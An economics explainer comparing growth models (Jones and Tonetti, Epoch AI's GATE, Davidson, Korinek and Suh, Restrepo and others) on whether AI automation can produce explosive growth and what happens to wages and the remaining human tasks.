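The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan reports that Moll lists five conditions for explosive growth. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, and people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, which is unlikely if σ is low. AI would also have to start improving itself through automated research, people would have to want all the extra output, and no major cyber incident could destroy trust and investment.

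The rule measures the first condition, and the historical record clearly supports Moll's view. Since 1950 the remaining tasks in the American economy have been halving about every forty years, and even in the computer industry halving has taken about seventeen years. But no technology in that record could do most cognitive work. METR forecasts that the remaining share of the tasks involved in developing AI will halve in about ten months once automation is well advanced. Growth of 10 per cent would require a much slower rate, a halving every ten years, but across the whole economy, including nursing, wiring and teaching.

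## Can growth become very fast before the last tasks are automated?

In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth stays low for decades because machines take over tasks slowly. In other models, automation depends on computing power, which improves much faster than ordinary machines, and growth can pass 20 per cent a year while people still do much of the work.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three sources of very fast growth. First, if an economy can buy more machines but not more workers, doubling the machines less than doubles output. If AI can do the work, the economy can buy labour too, so doubling both doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. Second, the AI labour force can expand much faster than a human population. Third, rapid automation produces a large rise in output within a few years, which can happen even if machines never do every task.

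### A cap on automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests partial automation in Davidson's 2023 model of the world economy. In the original model, AI eventually does every task. The modified version permanently stops automation at a chosen share of tasks, to represent work that humans keep doing because of laws or customers' preferences.

| Highest share of tasks machines can reach | Peak growth per year | Years of growth above 10% |
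|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | No end |
| 99% | 81% | 63 |
| 95% | 71% | 47 |
| 90% | 60% | 34 |
| 80% | 44% | 14 |
| 60% | 23% | 10 |
| 40% | 12% | 5 |
| 20% | 6% | None |

In most of these runs the boom starts in 2037 or 2038. Those dates reflect Davidson's 2023 assumptions about computing needs, and the argument doesn't depend on them. The peak growth rates are hard to take literally, since growth of 71 per cent a year would double world output about every sixteen months, and Davidson's model leaves out most of the delays in putting AI to work.

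The result is consistent with the idea of weak links. Output has to stay finite if people keep even 1 per cent of essential tasks, but the limit can be far above today's output, and an economy can grow fast on the way there. In the scenario where Jones and Tonetti leave 3 per cent of tasks to people for ever, output per worker could still rise about 18-fold from its 2023 level if σ is 0.3 and displaced workers can move to other tasks. That is enough for thirty years of growth at 10 per cent, or almost a century at 3 per cent. If displaced workers stay idle, the possible rise is less than threefold, or about eleven years of growth at 10 per cent.

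The two models can have roughly the same cap and still give very different growth rates. People did about 19 per cent of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list in 2023, so a cap that leaves them 3 per cent leaves about a sixth of today's human work. Davidson's list starts with almost nothing automated, so the nearest caps in the table are 80 and 90 per cent, where growth peaks at 44 and 60 per cent. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. The models differ mainly in how fast machines approach the cap. The match between the caps is rough, because Davidson weights tasks by earnings and Jones and Tonetti count them equally, but that can't explain such a large gap in growth.

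### A long tail instead of a cap

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* also simulates a long tail of tasks that need far more computation than the rest. Growth becomes very fast in these simulations too. The next table shows the peak growth rate in each case, compared with 109 per cent without a tail. The capped runs use a different baseline, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

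| Share of tasks in the tail | 1,000 times more compute | 1 million times more | 1 billion times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 75% | 45% | 37% |

If the tail holds a tenth of tasks, its length hardly affects peak growth. When the tail is small but very demanding, growth can peak before full automation. A short tail that holds half of all tasks gives a higher peak than a short tail that holds 30 per cent, presumably because so many tasks are automated in a late burst.

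In the most demanding case, half of all tasks need up to a billion times more computation before they can be automated. Economic growth stays above 10 per cent throughout the forty-one years it takes to automate every task, even though people are still doing some of the work.

### Growth in *GATE*

Epoch AI's *GATE* model represents investment in more detail and gives a similar result. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They had expected fast growth, but not with so few tasks automated.

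The production function in *GATE* shows where the growth comes from. With default settings it is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where Y is output, A is a constant, T is the combined output of all labour tasks and K is capital other than computers. "Digital workers", the model's name for AI labour, do the automated tasks. Suppose they are so plentiful that those tasks no longer limit output. If L workers spread out evenly over the share h of tasks that remain human, then

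T = L × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With L and K fixed, it follows that

growth = 0.65 × x/(1 − σ)

where x is again the automation rate. If displaced workers stay idle, the growth rate is only σ times as large.

This rule gives a rough idea of how sensitive the results are. In the next table, machines do 30 per cent of tasks and effective compute grows by half a power of ten a year, which is Davidson's estimate of growth without any help from AI. *GATE*'s default σ is about 0.61, and its default FLOP gap is about six powers of ten. The other two gaps in the table are the ends of *GATE*'s recommended range.

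| FLOP gap, in powers of ten | σ = 0.61, workers move | σ = 0.61, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 25% | 15% | 14% | 4% |
| 5.9 | 18% | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| 8.6 | 12% | 7% | 7% | 2% |

At the default settings, the rule gives growth of 18 per cent, a little less than in the full model, where heavy investment makes compute grow faster. Growth under the rule passes 30 per cent when machines do 58 per cent of tasks, which is within the range that Potlogea and Ho report.

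Growth varies from 2 to 25 per cent across the table, although every setting is within the range of published assumptions. Low substitution and immobile workers reduce growth most when combined. Potlogea and Ho say that much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent fast growth in *GATE*. They also test three extra frictions together, which are underinvestment in research, investors' uncertainty about whether AI can get beyond 30 per cent of tasks, and workers who never change tasks. They say growth is still 12 per cent when machines do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. But σ keeps its default value in that run, so it doesn't test the combination in the last column.

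Even in that column, growth eventually becomes fast. With the default gap, the rule gives 10 per cent growth once machines do 79 per cent of tasks and 30 per cent once they do 93 per cent. This is because *GATE* automates the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Seven or eight points a year is about a tenth of the remaining work when people do 70 per cent of tasks, but three-quarters of it when they do 10 per cent. If an S-curve with a slow finish replaced this ramp, the share of remaining work automated each year would level off and growth would stop accelerating.

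The supply of digital workers could also run short. *GATE* assumes that the hardest task needs a billion times as much computation per worker as the easiest. It estimates that the computing power available in early 2025 could run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, 20 billion on a task at the 30 per cent mark, 300 million at the halfway mark and only 10,000 on the hardest, compared with about 3.6 billion human workers in the world. Digital labour is therefore practically unlimited for the easier tasks as soon as AI can do them, but computing power must expand enormously before it is plentiful for the hardest ones.

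### The investment behind the boom

In the model's default run, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, a result Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely when they published it. Much of the growth comes from investment. The model assumes a planner who knows how AI will develop and decides how much to invest, and the best choice for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. By comparison, the Stargate project, a commitment to data centres by OpenAI and its partners, was worth $500 billion.

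At the model's starting price, $25 trillion buys about 2.5 × 10^31 operations a year, not counting the extra cost of building so quickly. Automation starts to rise at about 4 × 10^30 operations a year. The $200 billion that *GATE* assumes for actual AI investment at the start buys only 2 × 10^29. At that level of investment, automation would not start to rise until better chips and algorithms made up the difference.

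Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. Accounting for underinvestment in research and uncertainty among investors lowers the planner's initial spending only to about 15 per cent of output, and they say they can't fully explain the remaining gap. Investors may expect regulation or high taxes, or they may doubt that AI can do physical work. If investors are right about physical work, the model is wrong about more than investment, because it assumes AI without a body can replace every kind of labour.

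Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts. In the documentation, it warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns and tells users to check whether surprising results are errors in the numerical solution. Some omissions make the model's growth too slow, such as the lack of technological progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that great confidence is unjustified, whether in explosive growth or in its impossibility.

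### Which assumptions separate the models

The table compares *GATE* with the March version of Jones and Tonetti's model. Where two values appear, they come from the slower and the faster simulation.

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | *GATE*, default |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | United States | World |
| σ between tasks | 0.3 | About 0.61 |
| Share automated at the start | 81% in 2023 | 10% in 2025 |
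| Improvement of machines | 3.6 or 9.5 points a year faster than people | Effective compute per dollar more than doubles in a year |
| Investment | 20% of GDP, fixed | Planner's choice, with 24% of output for AI alone at first |
| Displaced workers | Move freely | Move freely |
| What sets the pace of automation | Trends since 1950, or in the computer industry since 1987 | Effective compute, with full automation at 10^36.5 operations |

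The starting shares differ mostly because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's list includes every task that machines have taken over since people tilled fields by hand. *GATE* counts tractors and factory machines as ordinary capital and lists only labour tasks, a tenth of which computers already do. Raising the automated share on the *GATE* list from 10 to 30 per cent means automating 22 per cent of the work people do now. Automating the same work would raise the share on Jones and Tonetti's list only from 81 to about 85 per cent.

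The values of σ come from similar evidence. *GATE* uses a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which found long-run elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labour, and applies a value from the middle of that range, 0.61, to tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that such estimates are an upper bound. Their argument applies equally to *GATE*, so 0.61 is probably too high. *GATE* also sets the elasticity between labour tasks and other capital at 1, which further weakens the bottlenecks.

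Even so, σ explains only a small part of the disagreement. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent, Jones and Tonetti's version of the growth rule gives 2.9 per cent growth with σ at 0.3 and 4.8 per cent with σ at 0.61. For growth to reach 20 per cent, the human share of tasks would have to shrink by 13.7 per cent a year with the lower σ and 7.7 per cent with the higher one, and both rates are at least four times as fast as automation since 1950. Worker mobility explains none of the difference between the main results, because both models let displaced workers move freely.

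A higher σ would have more influence in the long run, because it strengthens the feedback between automation and ideas. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for the strength of that feedback:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / total growth

With human improvement of 0.5 per cent, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent and total growth of 3 per cent, Φ is about 1 when σ is 0.3 and 1.6 when σ is 0.61. Growth would then eventually explode. But in the faster simulation, where Φ is about 2, this still takes forty years.

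The answer depends mainly on whether compute or history is the better guide to the pace of automation. For most of the period since 1950, engineers had to design a separate machine for each kind of work, so a better combine harvester did not help automate payroll. A new AI model can improve at thousands of tasks at once, as the MIT tests of text tasks show, which is a good reason to expect cognitive work to depart from the historical trend. But nobody has shown that more compute has a comparable effect on the automation of nursing, wiring or construction, and *GATE* includes no robots.

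A mixture of the two models is more plausible than either alone. Suppose AI takes over cognitive work, about half of what people are paid for, at the speed *GATE* implies, while physical work follows the older trend. In the capped simulations, limiting automation to 40 and 60 per cent gives five to ten years of double-digit growth, with peaks of 12 and 23 per cent respectively. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 gives slower growth. If the gain of 19 to 48 per cent from unlimited cognitive work arrived within five years, it would add 3.5 to 8 percentage points a year to growth, and the boost would then end. That would still be extraordinary for a rich country, and it would happen while people still did half of today's work.

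### What the weak-links model may leave out

Coey was responding to the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output in 2040 is only 4 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth. Coey considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation, but objects that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. It can therefore hardly change the mind of someone who believes AI is a new kind of technology.

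Coey suggests that inventors will concentrate on bottlenecks, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Inventors do have a strong incentive to be selective. Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023 imply that the average task people still do receives about six times as much spending as the average automated task. The best reply is that firms have always tried hardest to automate expensive labour, and Jones and Tonetti's accounting assumes that the tasks machines take over have above-average labour costs. The historical rate of 1.7 per cent already includes the effects of that effort, so directed innovation will make future growth faster only if AI is easier to direct than earlier technology was.

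That may well be true, and Coey also doubts that research will keep responding to spending as it has in the past. AI could make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The long-run results are very sensitive to this. In the slower simulation, the parameter φ, which measures how past discoveries affect the difficulty of new ones, is −2. Raising it to about −1.85 is enough to make growth explode eventually. The effect over the next few decades would be much smaller. Even if φ rose to −1, research spending that grows by 3 per cent a year would support annual growth in ideas of 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The model also has no separate stock of AI ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself faster than everything else.

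Coey would add digital workers as a third input beside capital and labour, with their own investment. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital can already fully replace a person in any task it can do, and a digital worker is capital in that sense. A separate input would therefore change the forecast only if digital workers could do many more tasks than other machines or became cheaper much faster, and *GATE* assumes both.

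A more serious omission is the help that machines can give people with the tasks that stay human. In the model, each task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person, and people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If AI assistance raised that to 3 per cent, growth would be 2.5 percentage points higher every year. If some tasks stayed human permanently, the final growth rate would also be 3 per cent instead of 0.5. There is little historical support for such a large effect. With σ at 0.3, the growth left for human improvement and all other progress since 1950 is about zero. It is 1.1 per cent a year if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them, and nobody has yet fitted a version with all the extensions to data.

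### Robots and the remaining bottlenecks

Bayesian Investor makes a more specific objection, about timing. He predicts robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, while Jones's slower simulation implies that machines won't reach this level until the 2040s or later. He argues that this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. Once robots can do the remaining work, σ stops mattering because human labour no longer limits output.

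This reasoning fits the growth rule better than the post's other claim does, which is that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from a low σ. A faster automation rate can produce growth of 30 per cent, while a σ of 0.61 at the old rate produces less than 5 per cent.

The evidence for the date is thin. Bayesian Investor extends METR's results for software tasks to physical work, cites two research systems for robot control as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, and considers most of the remaining problems to be ordinary hardware engineering. But METR's tests contain no physical tasks, and success in a laboratory doesn't show that a robot can rewire an old building safely. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a driverless race in 2005.

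Factories would also have to build the robots. Suppose they make one million in 2030 and double production every year. By the end of 2039 they will have made about a billion, which could do a large part of the world's physical work if each one ran day and night. If production grows by 50 per cent a year instead, the total is only about 113 million. Economic growth of 30 per cent a year by 2040 therefore needs both an early breakthrough and a decade of extremely fast growth in robot production.

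Bayesian Investor expects bottlenecks after 2030 to come mostly from things like energy rather than labour. The default version of *GATE* has no such limit, but an optional fixed factor can represent land or natural resources, with a weight of up to 0.3 in production. In the default version, going from 10 to 30 per cent automation raises output by 89 per cent once other capital has caught up. With the fixed factor at its maximum weight, and labour's weight reduced to match, the gain is 41 per cent. Full automation would remove the labour bottleneck but not the limit from land or natural resources.

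Rapid growth could also begin before most of the economy is automated. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* argues that extreme automation of a few activities might be enough, such as making computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. Together these could supply the energy, materials and machines for their own expansion. Human nurses and teachers wouldn't slow this expansion, because it doesn't use their work. Bayesian Investor likewise expects machines to do the tasks that growth needs, whether or not they take over dementia care or professional sport.

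Such a loop could increase physical production enormously and still have a modest effect on measured GDP. If the automated industries receive 5 per cent of spending and grow by 50 per cent a year, they add 2.5 percentage points to growth. With σ below 1, their share of spending falls as their products get cheaper. To raise growth throughout the economy, their machines would have to do the work that people still do elsewhere.

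## What happens to the people who do the remaining tasks?

People earn their living from the remaining tasks as long as machines can't do them. Each round of automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which tends to lower their pay. But it also makes what the automated tasks produce more plentiful, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

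### When machines take over 90 per cent of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI takes over 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026) that this is only one possibility. Workers may spend the whole day on the last tenth and each produce far more, or the occupation may need far fewer people.

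Suppose 100 lawyers write wills, and software takes over nine-tenths of the work on each will. The same lawyers can then write ten times as many. Whether they all keep their jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In the table, lawyers' hourly pay is assumed to stay the same, and the price of a will is assumed to fall in line with its cost.

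| Elasticity of demand | Lawyers needed if their time was the whole cost | Lawyers needed if their time was 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 316 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 47 |

In the last column, offices, insurance and software make up the other 40 per cent of the original cost, so the price falls by only 54 per cent. Keeping all 100 lawyers in work would then require an elasticity of about 3. Amodei's outcome therefore depends on demand responding very strongly to price, unless labour is nearly the whole cost of the product.

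Demand has sometimes been that responsive. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Automation first increased employment in these industries because cheaper products attracted so many new buyers. It reduced employment later, once most people had as much as they wanted. According to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, this pattern is likely to be common, because demand is usually elastic at high prices and becomes less elastic as prices fall. Industries with a lot of unmet demand are the most likely to add jobs.

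Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes an accounting clerk who is left with the difficult exceptions after software takes over routine bookkeeping. Fewer people are qualified for the new job, so pay can rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most difficult part instead, more people can do what is left, and pay can fall while employment rises.

### Concentrating on what is left

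Automation can raise a worker's value even if the machine does the task worse than the worker did. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows this with a model named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 idea that when a product requires many steps, the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others, so one bad step can ruin the whole product.

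Suppose a job has n tasks, and a worker who divides the day equally among them does each at quality q. Machines then take over k tasks at quality θ, and the worker spends the freed time on the others. If quality rises in proportion to time, output is multiplied by

(θ/q)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k)

The table applies this to a job with ten tasks.

| Tasks done by machines | Output if machines match the worker's old quality | Machine quality needed to keep output from falling |
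|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 times | 39% of the worker's |
| 5 | 32 times | 50% |
| 9 | 10 times | 77% |
| 10 | Unchanged | 100% |

When machines do nine of a job's ten tasks, the worker spends all day on the tenth and does it ten times as well as before. Replacing the worker with a machine that did the tenth task only as well as the worker used to would reduce output by 90 per cent. This makes the worker very valuable, so pay can rise even as the human share of tasks shrinks.

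The size of these gains depends on the assumption that ten times as much time gives ten times the quality. If quality rises only with the square root of time, output in the nine-task case rises 3.2-fold instead of tenfold. A lawyer who spends a whole day on a conversation that used to take an hour may improve it even less.

Handing over some tasks may also make workers worse at the ones they keep. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, considers jobs in which doing one task makes people better at related ones. A lawyer who never reads contracts, for example, may become worse at negotiating them. In such jobs, automating the first few tasks adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay in practice.

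Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on each other, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Their model also implies that firms may automate several tasks at once even if machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next.

This makes the last task risky for the worker. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 people $100,000 each, and software for one task costs $10 million. If that task is one of twenty equal ones, the software frees time worth at most $5 million a year. If it's the only task people still do, the software saves $100 million a year. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas uses this incentive to argue that lorry drivers, who mostly drive, are in more danger than management consultants, even though exposure indices rank consultants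 as more exposed. A worker's pay can also climb for years and then collapse when a machine becomes able to do the last task.

### From complements to substitutes

In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) finds the same reversal for the whole economy. In his model, every complex task has two steps that must both be done, and a machine can replace a person in either step.

Suppose each product needs one unit of each of two steps. There are 100 workers, and each worker or machine can do one unit of work, on either step it is able to do.

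| Machines | Steps they can do | Output | Output added by one more worker | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 50 | First | 75 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 300 | First | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 300 | Both | 200 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 9,900 | Both | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% |

With 50 machines, some people still do the first step, so an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. With 300, everyone has moved to the second step, and only more workers can raise output. People and machines are now complements, wages have doubled, and growth has stopped. Once machines can do the second step too, people and machines are substitutes again. Wages fall back to their starting level, and output can grow without limit.

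The example uses fixed proportions, which make the changes abrupt. Growiec's version allows some flexibility between steps, so under partial automation wages rise gradually towards a ceiling, while labour's share of income approaches 100 per cent. The human step that protects wages also limits growth. Under full automation, labour's share approaches zero.

Growiec's examples are less convincing than the model. He contrasts Kodak, which employed about 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen, and presents Amazon as selling books without any human input. But Amazon needed warehouse workers and drivers, and Instagram needs phones and data centres that other companies' workers build. He also derives technological unemployment by assuming a household that shares in the income from machines and can therefore afford to stop working, an option that people who own no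 machines would not have.

### The race between automation and capital

Wages can also collapse while there are still many tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which spreads the existing machines over more tasks, and investment, which adds machines.

In their model, one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker. The next table uses one of their examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.2. Output and wages are both 1 before any automation.

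| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines do about 82 per cent of tasks. They then fall by 85 per cent, even though output rises by another third. Past the peak, crowding workers into fewer tasks lowers wages by more than giving extra tasks to the plentiful machines raises them. Between 82 and 90 per cent automation, the labour in each human task rises by 80 per cent, and because the elasticity is so low, the value of an extra hour of labour falls sharply. At 91 per cent, each human task has as much labour as each automated task has capital. Beyond that point, some workers go back to automated tasks and are paid no more than it would cost to use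 a machine.

More capital postpones the fall in wages. If there were 100 units of capital per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90 per cent automation would be 17.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling what each machine can do would have the same effect as doubling the number of machines. Wages are therefore most at risk when software suddenly makes many new tasks automatable but there are too few machines or chips to do them all.

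Korinek and Suh also model wages when the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a constant rate, the automation rate. In their main simulations, σ is 0.5 and capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the automation rate is 1 per cent, wages eventually grow by 2 per cent a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18 per cent, when the automation rate is 9 per cent. It drops to 6 per cent when the automation rate is 15 per cent. If the automation rate is above 18 per cent, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there.

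These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a dollar of capital eventually produces 50 cents of output a year. If it produced 30 cents, wages would grow fastest at an automation rate of only 4 per cent and stop growing at 8 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate is 1.7 per cent, which is low enough that faster automation would help workers in either case.

In the simulation where machines can do every task after twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. Wages also collapse when a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, but they start to recover around year nine, once investment has made labour scarce again.

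Limited natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, with a weight of 10 per cent in production, wages peak after about ten years even at the slow automation rate of 1 per cent. After 25 years they have fallen to the return on capital, although some tasks always remain for humans. This happens because the fixed resource slows investment, so automation eventually outpaces it.

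### Bottleneck and accessory work

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work, called accessory work in a July 2025 draft. People may keep doing supplementary work without slowing growth, but their income from it does not keep growing.

He argues that machines take over all bottleneck work, which is the work growth cannot do without. Suppose computers did half the essential tasks and people did the other half. As computing power grew, the output of the first half would grow while the output of the second stayed nearly fixed. The price of the human tasks would rise until it became profitable to use computers for them, however much computation they needed. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because enough computing power can supply every essential task.

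From then on, the cost of computation limits wages. If AI needs $40 of computing to match an hour of a therapist's work, no clinic has to pay a therapist more than $40 an hour. People who do accessory work earn less than this limit, because at a higher wage it would be profitable to automate their work too. They keep this work partly because so many people are available to do it.

In Baumol's example, musicians' pay rose with factory productivity because factories also needed workers and bid up wages. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, employers pay people for that work only as much as the computing they save would cost. Musicians might still have an audience, but growth elsewhere would no longer raise their pay.

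Labour's share of income would then approach zero, although this could take a long time. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that of all computers combined at about 10^21. For eight billion people, his formula guarantees a labour share below 10 per cent only after computing power has doubled 16 to 26 times. The share could fall much sooner if AI needs less computation than a brain to do the same work.

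Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If wages did fall lower, workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn their old wages. Some workers can still lose while others gain, and the proof fails if the zone needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

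This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's 85 per cent fall in wages because they measure wages from different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing capital. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages also end no lower than they were before any automation, and workers lose only the gains from earlier machines. Today's wages already include a large gain from machines, so Restrepo's floor gives today's workers less protection than it appears to.

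The path to this future depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks gradually, and total wages rise smoothly, with temporary declines for particular workers. If algorithms are the obstacle, a breakthrough can automate a task at once. Workers who do the last task that requires their skill earn a large premium until the breakthrough, and then their pay suddenly drops.

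*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes that people would become unnecessary. It argues that someone has to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. It also argues that unchecked AI work can look valuable while damaging the economy. The argument is persuasive as long as AI makes errors that people can catch. But Restrepo assumes AI that can do all work, including checking, so the two accounts disagree more about whether such AI will exist than about its effects.

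### Could physical work stay too expensive to automate?

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that some essential physical tasks may need so much computation that people keep doing them. Restrepo's model already lets the computation needed for automation differ by task and includes the control of robots, although Bara describes it as assuming that all tasks need the same amount. Bara instead allows a task to need infinite computation, or total computing power to stop growing. If every task needs a finite amount and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do the physical work too.

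The claim that automating physical work would take infinite computation is hard to defend, because people do this work with finite brains and bodies. It is more plausible that the computation needed is finite but will stay too high for decades. Bara illustrates this with an economy that has one cognitive and one physical task. Automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as automating an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those two dates, workers receive half of all income.

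The 92-year figure comes from inconsistent numbers. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10^22 operations a second, but the example uses 10^22 a year, which is about 30 million times less. The example also includes only about 500,000 workers. With the higher capacity and 3.6 billion workers, there is already enough computing power for the cognitive work, and the wait for the physical work is about 50 years. If computing power doubled every year, that wait would be less than 15 years. These estimates cover only computation, so a shortage of robots, or of safe and cheap hands for them, could lengthen the wait.

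During such a wait, physical work could become better paid relative to office work. In all three scenarios of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, employment shifts out of cognitive occupations. Wages in those occupations grow more slowly than they would without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster. How much physical workers gain depends partly on how many former office workers can do physical jobs.

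The effect on growth depends on how well cognitive work can substitute for physical work. Bara assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so workers' share of income stays at half and output still grows by about 10 per cent a year while people do all the physical work. The evidence suggests that σ is below 1. In that case, physical workers would have a stronger bargaining position and labour's share would rise towards 100 per cent, but growth would slow, as in Growiec's partial automation.

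## How long have leftover human tasks lasted in practice?

In the United States, tasks that had not yet been automated have usually stayed with people for a long time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023. At the average automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year, a task that people did in 1950 had roughly an even chance of still being done by people forty years later.

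| Period | Tasks left to people, start and end | Rise in automated share per year | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 67% to 45% | 0.9 points | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 45% to 28% | 0.7 points | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 28% to 19% | 0.4 points | 1.7% |

The automated share has risen more slowly in each period, as expected near the top of an S-curve, but the automation rate has hardly changed. This fits the logistic and Pareto curves, on which each halving of the remaining tasks eventually takes about as long as the one before. The data so far show no group of tasks at which automation stalls, but four data points can't rule one out in the last fifth of tasks.

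The automation rate varies widely between industries. Between 1987 and 2017, it was 4.2 per cent a year in computer manufacturing, 2.4 per cent in motor vehicles and 1.6 per cent in retail. At those rates, the remaining human tasks halve in about 17, 29 and 43 years. Retail had automated only about half of its tasks by 2017.

### Where the estimates come from

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT because research assistants would have taken too long to search the literature on each industry. They asked it for about 150 tasks per industry, each of which had to be essential, possible for people to do, and part of the industry's work both in 1950 and today. Its automation ratings could be partial, such as 35 per cent, and a half-automated task counts as half in the results. The ratings also had to allow for how many producers had adopted the machine, so the results measure deployment.

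The count includes only tasks that are at least 75 years old, so it omits newer human work, such as repairing computers. Including that work would probably raise the human share above 19 per cent. The age requirement also excludes tasks that disappeared along with the products they served.

The estimates have no margins of error yet, though Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to produce some. In their January slides, they mention Google's Gemini as a check but give no separate results for it. The procedure was also rough in places. In the published instructions for motor vehicles, Jones and Tonetti ask the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the version for agriculture. In their January paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

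### If automation had stopped in 1950

These estimates also underlie Jones and Tonetti's finding that the economy would have missed most of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no new tasks. The calculation splits growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = other improvements + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do, in percentage points a year. Historically, the lead has been 3.6 and capital's average share 0.35. Multiplying the two and adding −0.1 for other improvements gives TFP growth of about 1.2 per cent a year.

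If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that spending on them would have shrunk towards nothing. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been practically zero instead of 42 per cent, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing to growth. Growth would have averaged about 1 percentage point a year less, a loss of 87 per cent of the total. The next table shows how the result depends on σ.

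| σ | Machines' lead, points per year | Other improvements per year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | −0.1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | −0.9% | 134% |

A loss above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen. All three losses are lower bounds, because Jones and Tonetti assume only that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average human task.

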